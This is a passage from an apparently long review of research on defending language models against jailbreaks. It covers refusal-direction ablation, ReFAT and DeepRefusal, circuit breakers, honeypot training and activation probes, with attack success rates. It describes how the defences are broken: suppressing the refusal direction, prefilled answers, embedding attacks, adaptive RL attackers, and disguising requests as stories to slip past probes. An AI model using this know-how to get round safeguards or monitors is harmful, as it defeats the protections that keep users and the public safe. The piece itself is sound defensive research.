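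Xie and colleagues reported that attack success fell by about 95% on average across models. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of suffix search fell from 24% to 2%. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, fell from 87.1% to 0.2%, and attacks that write the start of the answer for the model fell from 86.8% to 0.4%. However, CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B, and suppressing the refusal direction still worked 36.9% of the time on Llama 2 7B.

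The researchers also removed each ingredient in turn, which makes it possible to see how much the refusal direction contributed on Llama 3:

| Training | Suffix search | CodeAttack | Answer started for the model | Direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful openings only | 50.0% | 46.7% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Suppressed direction only | 50.0% | 5.2% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

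Suppressing the refusal direction provided most of the protection against CodeAttack. Neither this nor the other ingredient gave much protection against suffix attacks alone, but together they nearly stopped them. Finding the refusal direction therefore contributed to the result but doesn't fully explain it.

The two groups disagree on whether to recalculate the refusal direction during training. Yu and colleagues recalculated it throughout because the weights change. Xie and colleagues found recalculated directions unstable, so they fixed one at the start. When they tried recalculating, attacks that suppressed the direction in the finished model succeeded 75.8% of the time.

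DeepRefusal also made the model more cautious. The model refused 28.5% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 20.0% after the same training without suppression. Suppressing the direction every time raised the rate to 49.5%. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, fell from 6.89 to 5.94, though its general knowledge score hardly changed.

### What other groups found

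Two studies from November 2026 retrained ReFAT from scratch, and both reported less favourable results than the original paper. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On a score combining harm, answer quality and retained knowledge, ReFAT did worse than the undefended model on five of the eight. On Qwen2.5 7B, ReFAT raised the average harm score from 0.10 to 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1, under an attack in which testers wrote the start of the answer.

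These results provide little evidence about ReFAT's resistance to jailbreak prompts, because four of the five attacks altered the weights and none reworded requests. Brugere and colleagues were also comparing ReFAT with a defence of their own, and they ran ReFAT at its default settings, which Yu and colleagues had chosen for other models. They found that tuning improved most defences. Even so, the results give little reason to hope that ReFAT would protect a downloaded model from its owner.

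In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) worked mainly with one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. They counted how many directions a tester had to suppress, one after another, before the model clearly refused fewer than 30% of 500 harmful requests. The count was 4 for the original model and 9 or 12 for ReFAT versions, so ReFAT did spread refusal over more directions. But those versions refused 23.8% and 21.2% of harmless requests, compared with 7.8% for the original. Yu and colleagues had added 150 examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which may explain why they didn't see this increase.

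Merchan and colleagues' own method trains the model to make its average activations on harmful and harmless requests more alike. It looked better than ReFAT in the first test, where testers had to suppress 11 directions to overcome refusal and the model refused only 3.6% of harmless requests. But that test followed the usual practice of ignoring the last fifth of the layers. When Merchan and colleagues included those layers, suppressing 3 directions was enough, while the original model still refused with 20 suppressed. Training seems to have moved the vulnerable part of refusal into the layers that the standard test ignores. On a second small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the method didn't help, since suppressing 1 direction was enough, compared with 2 for the original.

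In the Llama 2 7B study by Abbas and colleagues, latent adversarial training, which disturbs the hidden layers, concentrated refusal in fewer directions and made it easier to locate. This was also unexpected, since random-looking disturbances might be expected to scatter refusal over many directions. After latent adversarial training, the two most important directions explained about 74% of the variation in the differences between activations on paired harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% for the ordinary chat model and 49% after training on embedding attacks. The direction calculated from the latently trained model was also the most damaging one when applied to the other two models.

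### One direction or many?

The claim that a single direction controls refusal has not survived in its simple form. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, stopped relying on averages and used gradients to search for directions that control refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families they found several, and also whole cones of them. A cone here is the set of all mixtures

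$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n,\qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of a few perpendicular directions *b*, excluding the case where every *λ* is zero. Any direction inside the cone can switch refusal on or off.

Perpendicular directions may still depend on each other, because suppressing one at an early layer can change how strongly the model uses another at a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that don't affect each other at any layer, and still found more than one. A defender who trains a model with one direction suppressed is preparing it for only one way in which refusal can fail.

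Another correction is that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate. Zhao and colleagues found a direction for each, at different tokens. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) built on this in *Minionese* by translating harmful requests into 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of the requests in English and four other widely used languages, but with more than 70% in languages with less training data. For some of those languages, including Turkish and Hindi, a simple classifier reading the activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the model represented the harm even when it complied.

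Jailbreaks differ in whether they disturb a model's refusal signal, its harmfulness signal, or both, according to *HARC* (2026). DAN, a role-play prompt, lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR made requests look harmless while the refusal signal stayed active, and CodeAttack lowered both signals. These results are hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks share one general mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) had already found that successful jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal in most of the models it covered, but that the types that reduced it most were not the ones that worked most often.

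In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues examined whether different kinds of refusal share a direction. They studied eleven categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories involved harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others covered harmless cases, such as incomplete questions and requests for things the model can't do. They calculated a direction for each category and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

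Yet adding almost any of the eleven directions had the same effect on how often the models refused. At the strengths reported, most directions made a model refuse nearly every request, including harmless ones. The wording of the refusals differed, as directions from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while directions from harmful requests produced references to safety and law.

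Suppressing the direction from one general safety category turned only 2% to 14% of refusals in a mixed test into answers, depending on the model. Suppressing a direction calculated from all eleven categories together turned 70% to 87% of them into answers. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core, with additional features for particular topics and styles. They don't claim that this holds for much larger models.

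So the original finding still holds as a way to control refusal in many models, but it does not fully explain how they refuse. This limits its use as a defence at run time. A defender who adds the direction on every request gets a model that also refuses harmless ones, so the defender needs a separate way to tell which requests are harmful.

### Why refusal concentrates

Models handle requests as different as malware and hate speech in nearly the same way. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) attributes this partly to repetitive training data. Many example refusals start with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", so training pushes the activation in a similar direction whatever the request, towards producing the same first token.

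Labunets measures this with the stable rank, a rough count of how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. For the first tokens of *N* refusals it comes to

$$\frac{N}{\max_k c_k}$$

where *c* is the number of refusals that begin with token *k*. If all 80 refusals in a data set begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If they are split evenly among 16 openings, it is 16. The corresponding figure for the activations of OLMo-2 1B, calculated on sets of 60 prompts, was only about 1 to 3.

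The study could follow refusal through training because the Allen Institute for AI had released intermediate versions of OLMo-2 as well as the final one. The base model hardly refused anything, and suppressing the calculated direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests tested, and a working refusal direction had appeared.

In the most direct test, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy's refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, and training stopped once the copy refused at least 60% of the questions. When the openings were more varied, the refusals spread over more directions, and suppressing a single direction reduced them less.

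If this holds more widely, developers could make refusal somewhat more robust with little extra effort, just by varying how their example refusals begin. But the evidence is one experiment on a model with a billion parameters, using harmless questions. Labunets did not test suppressing several directions at once and doubts that varied wording would be a complete defence.

### Whose discovery was it?

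The same finding lets anyone who has a model's weights disable its refusals. Arditi and colleagues wrote that their results show "how defenseless current open-source chat models are", and hoped to inform the debate about responsible release. Attackers with the weights could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, so the finding only gave them a simpler and cheaper way to do it.

Much of the later defensive work tries to undo that gain. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a false signal so that an attacker suppresses the wrong direction. On Llama 3 8B, this cut the success of the standard attack from 85% to 1.8%, using a small fraction of the resources needed for retraining. Truong's *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) also hides the signal but is less effective, improving refusal after an attack by about 2 points on Llama 3 8B and 15 on Gemma 2 9B. *Fool's Gold* (2026)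 notes in its survey that one trained defence still failed in 49% to 68% of cases against variants of the attack, according to that defence's own evaluation.

These defences should not count as a benefit of the discovery, because at best they make open models as robust as they were before it. An owner who can't suppress the direction can still fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

ReFAT and DeepRefusal are stronger evidence of defensive value because they also made models more resistant to jailbreak prompts, which threaten closed models too. The developer of a closed model can calculate the refusal direction and train against it, while outsiders can't suppress it through a text interface. The finding therefore favours defenders of closed models, provided that developers use it, but it favours attackers of open models. Open models released before the finding are especially vulnerable because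 nobody can add ReFAT to copies that people have already downloaded.

Arditi and colleagues also showed that suppressing the direction disables refusal in models with up to 72 billion parameters, whereas the original ReFAT and DeepRefusal experiments tested models with no more than 8 billion. The claim that training against the direction would protect a model of the size companies now deploy is still an extrapolation.

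## How do circuit breakers work, and did they survive stronger attacks?

Adversarial training and ReFAT both teach a model to refuse under harder conditions. In 2024, Zou and colleagues argued that refusal training leaves the model able to write the harmful answer, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still obtain it. Their method, circuit breakers, is instead meant to disrupt the model's activations when it starts to write a harmful answer, so that the text turns into nonsense.

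Circuit breakers would spare defenders from having to predict attacks. Thousands of differently worded prompts can lead to the same instructions for a bomb, and Zou and colleagues assumed that the activations that produce those instructions don't depend on the prompt. If that is right, the trainer needs examples of harmful answers but not of jailbreaks.

### Two sets of examples

The main circuit breaker technique, representation rerouting, uses two data sets. The circuit breaker set contains about 5,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, both written by a language model without safeguards. Because the researchers planned to test on HarmBench, they dropped any example that closely resembled a HarmBench request.

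The retain set contains text that the model should keep handling as before. It consists of ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Llama 3 needed changes to the training data because it already refuses harmful requests well. Training can only reroute harmful activations if they occur, and a harmful request tends to trigger a refusal instead. The researchers therefore included harmful answers without the requests, which cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added correct refusals to the retain set so that training wouldn't damage the model's existing refusals. Without these added refusals, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but the model became less useful.

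### The two losses

The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy by adding small matrices to its layers. Both copies read the same text, and the trainer compares their activations. For harmful text, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h_{\text{new}}\cdot h_{\text{old}}}{\lVert h_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two activations, and the maximum keeps only its positive part.

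Suppose the original model's activation on a harmful answer is (4, 3), which has length 5. Before training, the new model's activation is the same, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. After some updates it might be (5, 0), also of length 5. The loss is then

$$\frac{5\times 4+0\times 3}{5\times 5}=0.8$$

If further updates turn it to (3, −4), the product is 12 − 12 = 0. The new activation is perpendicular to the old one, so the loss is zero and training stops turning the activation. The loss is also zero for (−4, −3), where the cosine is −1, so turning further would not reduce it. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, a vast number of directions are perpendicular to the original, and the loss is zero for all of them.

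For text in the retain set, the loss is the plain distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\lVert h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

If a harmless answer's activation moves from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4), the loss is 0.5. Unlike the cosine, this distance also penalises a change in length, so the loss stays low only if harmless activations remain almost exactly where they were.

The total loss at update *t* of *T* is

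$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

For Llama 3, *α* was 10 and *T* was 150, so the weights on rerouting and retaining start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through training, and end at 5 each. Early training therefore mostly disrupts harmful activations, while later training puts increasing weight on preserving the others.

Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Training took 20 minutes on one A100 chip, a small fraction of R2D2's computing time. They also tried pushing harmful activations towards random vectors. On Llama 3, two versions failed to train, and a third had an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

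### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the method on the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The average in the table covers ten tests, one of which makes harmful requests directly, without an attack. The last row gives the share of 500 harmless requests from real ChatGPT users that the model refused.

| Test | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
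|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Suffix search | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Conversation score (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

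R2D2 averaged 31.7% on the same ten tests and had a lower conversation score, so circuit breakers seemed to make models far more robust with almost no loss of capability. The fourth row fits the theory particularly well, because ordinary refusal is weak once an attacker has written the first words of the answer, while circuit breakers keep acting as the answer continues. Needless refusals nearly tripled on Llama 3, to 6.2%, but this was still well below the 20.6% the researchers measured for Claude 3 Opus.

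The method also reduced harmful outputs in models that do more than chat. On a model that reads images, the success rate of attacks using specially altered images fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. On a version of Llama 3 that could call software tools, compliance with harmful requests fell from 82% to 14% when the tester forced the model to begin with a tool call.

These tests had two important limits. The researchers chose their training settings using ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench, and the final tests used general attacks that nobody had adapted to defeat circuit breakers. Defenders may not have to predict attacks, but they still need training examples that cover the kinds of harm they want to prevent. When the researchers trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest in that category, and training on cybercrime alone carried over less well than training on broader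 illegal activity.

### A suspiciously good result

The first published challenge concerned the embedding attack. In image recognition, an attacker who can change the input without limit should always succeed. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, noticed that the embedding attack had no such limit but succeeded only 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. They suspected that the attack was working badly, which would make the defence look stronger than it was.

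The researchers made three changes to the original attack. They replaced the rule for updating the embeddings, because it was very sensitive to its step size, and they started the search from an ordinary English instruction instead of a row of identical letters. These two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. Finally, they had the model write 20 answers at different points during each attack and counted the attack as a success if any answer was harmful. This raised both rates to 100%, even though they hadn't tuned any of the settings.

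The last change altered the attack and also made success easier to achieve, because only one of 20 answers had to be harmful. That is the right standard for anyone who has downloaded a model, since generating 20 answers takes very little computing. Schwinn and Geisler also checked by hand 20 answers that the automated judge had counted as harmful. The judge was wrong about one, but other answers to the same request were harmful.

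The result doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than other defences, because the same attack reached a 100% success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and the first Mistral 7B. Schwinn and Geisler called such attacks an unrealistically strong test for closed models, whose users can send only text. They recommended the attacks mainly as a sanity check. If a defence seems to resist an attacker with unlimited control over the embeddings, the tester should first look for a fault in the attack.

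They thanked Zou and colleagues for offering to help with the check and for publishing their code and trained models, which had "considerably reduced the effort" involved. They also mentioned early reports from other testers that people could jailbreak the models by hand.

Circuit breakers also did worse against ordinary text prompts when other researchers tested them. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) used 100 prompts made by suffix search and found that Llama 3 with circuit breakers answered safely only 65% of the time. That implies an attack success rate of 35%, compared with 2.5% in the original paper. This is weak evidence, because the test served as a baseline for a competing defence and used a different judge. *From Detection to Refusal* also describes circuit breakers as steering activations towards a preset refusal direction, an option that Zou and colleagues had mentioned but left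 for future work.

### Attackers who know the defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a much broader re-test called *The Attacker Moves Second*. They objected that most researchers tested defences with fixed lists of old attack prompts, or with general-purpose attacks on a small budget, whereas a real attacker would study the defence and keep trying.

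Researchers attacked twelve published defences, choosing for each the methods they thought most likely to work. Three of the methods were automated, and each repeatedly proposed a prompt, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and revised them.

- The gradient method was ordinary suffix search, which they used against only one defence.
- In the reinforcement learning method, a language model wrote the prompts, and training rewarded it for those that worked.
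- In the search method, a language model rewrote the best prompts from a growing pool, with up to 800 queries per target.
- The fourth method was an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

Only two of the twelve defences, circuit breakers and an optimized safety instruction called RPO, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten targeted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model processes for someone else. The table gives the success of automated attacks. The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters come from tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model.

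| Type of defence | Defences and attack success |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting 99%, RPO 98%, Prompt Sandwiching 95% |
| Extra training | Circuit breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, Meta SecAlign 96% |
| Separate filter | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON 95% |

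Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. On 29 combinations of defence and model that both groups attacked, the search method succeeded on 69%, while at least one human competitor succeeded on each. The strongest competitor to attempt all 29 reached 75%.

The choice of model mattered as much as most of the added defences. The search method succeeded 75% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. It succeeded more often than that against Gemini 2.5 Pro with every added defence except PIGuard. None of the 29 combinations involved circuit breakers, because the competition covered only prompt injection.

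Circuit breakers were tested only against the reinforcement learning attacker. That attacker received the method section of the circuit breaker paper, so it was fully adaptive. For each HarmBench request, it ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and after each attempt it received the model's answer and a score. The score combined a judge's verdict with the probability the model assigned to a harmful target text. The attacker succeeded on 100% of requests.

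Thirty-two sessions of five attempts make 160 attempts per request. If a request counts as broken once any attempt works, attempts that each have an independent 3% chance of working will break about 99% of requests. The 100% figure could therefore come from a defence that stops most individual attempts. It still rules out the conclusion readers were likely to draw from the original 3.8%, that a determined attacker would usually fail. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much effort an attacker needed to beat each defence. They wrote that a defence shouldn't count as secure if someone can beat it with a day of computing on ordinary hardware.

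Retries alone can account for much of the gap between published results and real attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested defences that rewrite the prompt or check the answer, rather than circuit breakers, against a fixed set of prompts and an attacker allowed ten attempts. On Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate against the best defence rose from 9.7% with the fixed prompts to 45.0% with ten attempts. Most of the rise remained when the attacker never saw the model's replies. On one of the two models tested, the weaker of two defences looked stronger against the fixed prompts.

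The reason circuit breakers failed is less clear. Nasr and colleagues placed them among defences trained on existing attacks and concluded that such training doesn't carry over to new ones. But representation rerouting trains on harmful answers, not on attacks, so this explanation doesn't quite fit. Alternatively, the loss may measure the wrong thing. It reaches zero once the activations at two layers are perpendicular to the original ones, but the model might still give harmful text a fairly high probability. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) raised this risk in *Training with Honeypots*, which builds on the method, and added a separate penalty for harmful text that remained too probable. Nobody seems to have tested whether this is how the reinforcement learning attacker got past circuit breakers.

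### Training a model to fail harmlessly

Simko and colleagues accepted that some attacks will succeed and tried to make the resulting answers less useful. They trained models on honeypots, a computer security term for decoys that look valuable to intruders. Here, a honeypot is an answer that stays on the subject of a harmful request and looks harmful to an automated judge, but contains nothing anyone could use.

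They took the harmful requests and answers that Zou and colleagues had released and had another model write a honeypot for each request. Four common judges flagged 84% to 95% of the honeypots as harmful, almost as many as the genuinely harmful answers. Six AI safety researchers rated how usable the answers were on a scale from 0 to 4, giving the harmful ones an average of 3.38 and the honeypots 1.50.

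Training treats both kinds of answer as bad, but the honeypot as less bad. An extra loss expresses this preference:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_{\text{honeypot}}-s_{\text{harmful}}-m)\big)$$

Here *s* is the average log-probability per token that the model gives an answer, and *σ* is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant *m* sets how much higher the honeypot should score than the harmful answer, and *β* sets how sensitive the loss is to the difference between their scores. With *β* = 2 and *m* = 0.5, the loss is about 3.05 if *s* is −3 for the honeypot and −2 for the harmful answer. If training lowers the harmful answer's score to −5, the loss falls to about 0.05. The circuit breaker version also reroutes the activations of both kinds of answer.

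The researchers tested the result with an adaptive attacker modelled on the one from *The Attacker Moves Second*. The table's middle column averages results from four judges. The last column shows results from one of those four, a stricter judge instructed to count only practically usable help.

| Model and training | Attack success, average of four judges | Usable harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 84.9% | 66.3% |
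| Circuit breakers | 47.4% | 12.7% |
| Circuit breakers and honeypots | 54.6% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 77.3% | 60.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 72.8% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers and honeypots | 55.1% | 8.3% |

Honeypots helped a great deal on Qwen3 but made results worse on Llama 3. The researchers had used embedding attacks to choose how strong to make the honeypot training, and the very strong setting they picked for Llama 3 apparently worked poorly against an attacker who writes text. In the human ratings, which cover only Qwen3, the average usability of the answers the attacker obtained fell from 1.95 with circuit breakers alone to 0.84 with honeypots added. Part of that drop came from refusals, which rose from 25% to 57% of the rated answers.

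The table also shows that ordinary circuit breakers cut usable help on Llama 3 from 66.3% to 12.7% against this attacker. That is a large effect for a defence with a 100% failure rate in the earlier test, but the attackers in the two tests had very different resources. Simko and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker for at most 50 steps and gave it 15 minutes per request. More time or a stronger attacking model would probably have raised the figures.

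The measured success rate also depended heavily on the judge. The same attacks on Llama 3 with circuit breakers had a 98.0% success rate according to WildGuard and 38.1% according to HarmBench's own judge. Some judges seem to count answers that trail off into nonsense as harmful because they aren't refusals. Whether circuit breakers survived therefore depends partly on whether a successful attack only has to get past the refusal or has to produce something useful.

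Honeypots don't reliably protect models that attackers can download. In one test, the attacker trained a short string of embeddings on usable harmful answers, an attack that requires access to the model's weights. Against circuit breakers alone, it succeeded 77% of the time on both Qwen3 and Llama 3. With honeypots, the rate fell to 53% on Qwen3 but rose to 92% on Llama 3.

### What is a failed defence worth?

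Research on open models may have produced few real defences. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that another decade of work on attacks and defences may produce no meaningful progress. They point out that nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer and that attackers can send any text. People still find the strongest attacks by hand, so a defender can't rely on a program to find the worst case. They count methods related to circuit breakers, such as latent adversarial training, among the defences whose security nobody can analyse in a well-defined way.

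The same thing happened in image recognition, where adaptive attacks defeated more than 50 defences published at leading venues, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025). Later testers often needed only standard attacks that already existed when the defence was published. If defensive value means harm averted, these broken defences add little to it.

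A broken defence can do harm if people believe in it. For example, a company might have a chat model that fails against 80% of determined attacks and a filter that catches three quarters of those, so 20% get through. The company reads that circuit breakers cut attack success to 4%, so it installs them and drops the filter to save money. If half of determined attacks actually defeat the circuit breakers, the share getting through rises from 20% to 50%, while the company thinks its security has improved. An outsider who exposes the weakness before the company drops the filter would prevent that increase without inventing a new defence.

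The second reading is that open access made it possible to discover the failures. The main argument for it is that Schwinn and Geisler could correct the original claims in the same year because they had the exact models those claims were about. They could change one part of the attack at a time and see what each change did.

Closed models make this kind of correction harder. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of the 2023 suffix attacks, which researchers optimized on open models but which also worked on the largest closed ones. Some providers soon updated their models to resist the attacks, but outsiders still can't tell whether the models themselves became more robust.

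But some of the failures that Nasr and colleagues exposed could have been found without open weights. They beat Model Armor, a proprietary Google filter, while it protected a closed model, and they needed only the filter's confidence scores and decisions. Their attack on circuit breakers didn't use gradients either, though it did use token probabilities, which many closed services don't provide. A company could run the same attack on its own defences in private, and staff from three of the largest developers co-wrote the paper. The greater benefit of open access is that people without a stake in the defence can test it and publish the results.

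Correcting a mistake also only returns the field to where it was before. The second reading requires a lasting gain, and the best candidate is better testing. Simko and colleagues included an adaptive attacker in their own evaluation and reported that honeypots made Llama 3 less robust, whereas the adaptive tests of circuit breakers came from other researchers. This is only one example, and several 2026 defences in the adversarial training literature were still published without an attack designed against them.

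In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues expected independent re-tests to become rare, because language models are expensive to run and existing attacks are slow. Two later studies suggest they were too pessimistic. *The Attacker Moves Second* appeared eight months later, although few groups have the resources that went into it. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their attacks on a single consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory and used a laptop to judge the answers. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reliable evaluation of safeguards as a challenge and the safeguards' effect on real attacks as uncertain.

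The claim that circuit breakers are robust to unforeseen attacks was wrong, but they do seem to give some protection against weaker attackers, at least on Llama 3. Open access made it much easier to correct the claim early. It also supplied tools for both attack and defense, since the harmful training examples, the honeypots and the adaptive attacker of Simko and colleagues all came from language models without working safeguards.

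Almost all of this work on circuit breakers used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It therefore shows the value of having some capable open models to test on, but gives much less support for releasing the weights of the most capable model available.

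## Has this research reached the safeguards of closed models?

Defences developed on open models can protect users of closed models only if closed developers adopt them or build on them. The best-documented link between open-model research and closed-model safeguards is the activation probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether a conversation is harmful. Probes are simpler than adversarial training or circuit breakers. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each described probes for protecting their own models.

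A probe leaves the model as it is. When the probe's score is high enough, the company can block the answer or send the conversation to a slower, more careful check.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, a developer runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and stores the activations from one or more layers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a prompt of *n* tokens with activations *h*, the average score is

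$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(w\cdot h_j+b\right)$$

A standard function then turns *s* into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until harmful prompts get probabilities near 1 and harmless ones get probabilities near 0. Suppose *w* = (0.5, −1) and *b* = 0. An average activation of (4, 1) gives a score of 1 and a probability of 73%, while (1, 2) gives −1.5 and 18%. The refusal direction is a similar tool, but researchers find it by subtracting two averages instead of fitting weights to labels, as they do for a probe.

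In the 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model.

Probes are cheap because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work through an example based on Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers at each of 46 layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each number:

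$$2\times 46\times 4{,}096\approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The actual overhead is slightly higher, because the system has to wait for the probe's score before it releases each piece of text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this at the AI company Reflection AI in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, using a large model running on four GPUs. With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared those GPUs cut the output by 4.8%. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%.

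### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard for any detector because a request to find a vulnerability in some code may come from an attacker or from the code's owner.

Their main problem was prompt length. They trained on short prompts, but Gemini users can paste in entire codebases, and the long harmless prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score 8 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 3.5 in a prompt of 40 tokens, which clearly indicates harm, but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

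Using the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another, because a long prompt has many tokens that might score high by accident. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. A small neural network first transforms each activation. The probe then takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one:

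$$s=\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here *v* is a token's score for harm and *α* is a learned measure of how much the token matters. In the example above, the result is 8 whether the prompt has 40 tokens or 100,000.

The table compares this design with older ones. An attention probe also uses learned weights, but it averages over the whole prompt. The last column covers requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

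| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

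Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe gets a similar result when trained only on short prompts.

In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest overall error, at 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the probe they selected and 2.50% for another probe. These results don't support their claim that the other probe outperforms all the language models they tested as detectors. Overall error is also a poor measure of performance against determined attackers. Because nearly all real traffic is harmless, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose thresholds and scored results.

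The strongest arrangement combined the two kinds of detector in a cascade, in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of the prompts, the error was lower than for either detector alone, and the cost was roughly a fiftieth of having Flash read every prompt. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

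According to Kramár and colleagues, these findings informed the deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini. They also write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". An attacker may need little effort, as the last column of the table shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one story for each request without studying the probe, and the selected probe missed 42.5% of the stories, hardly fewer than the older attention probe missed.

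Alfano and colleagues' newer probe leaves the same question open. When they replayed attacks that had succeeded against Reflection AI's model, the probe cut the share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. Even without adaptation, at least one successful attack went undetected for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

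### Where Google's design came from

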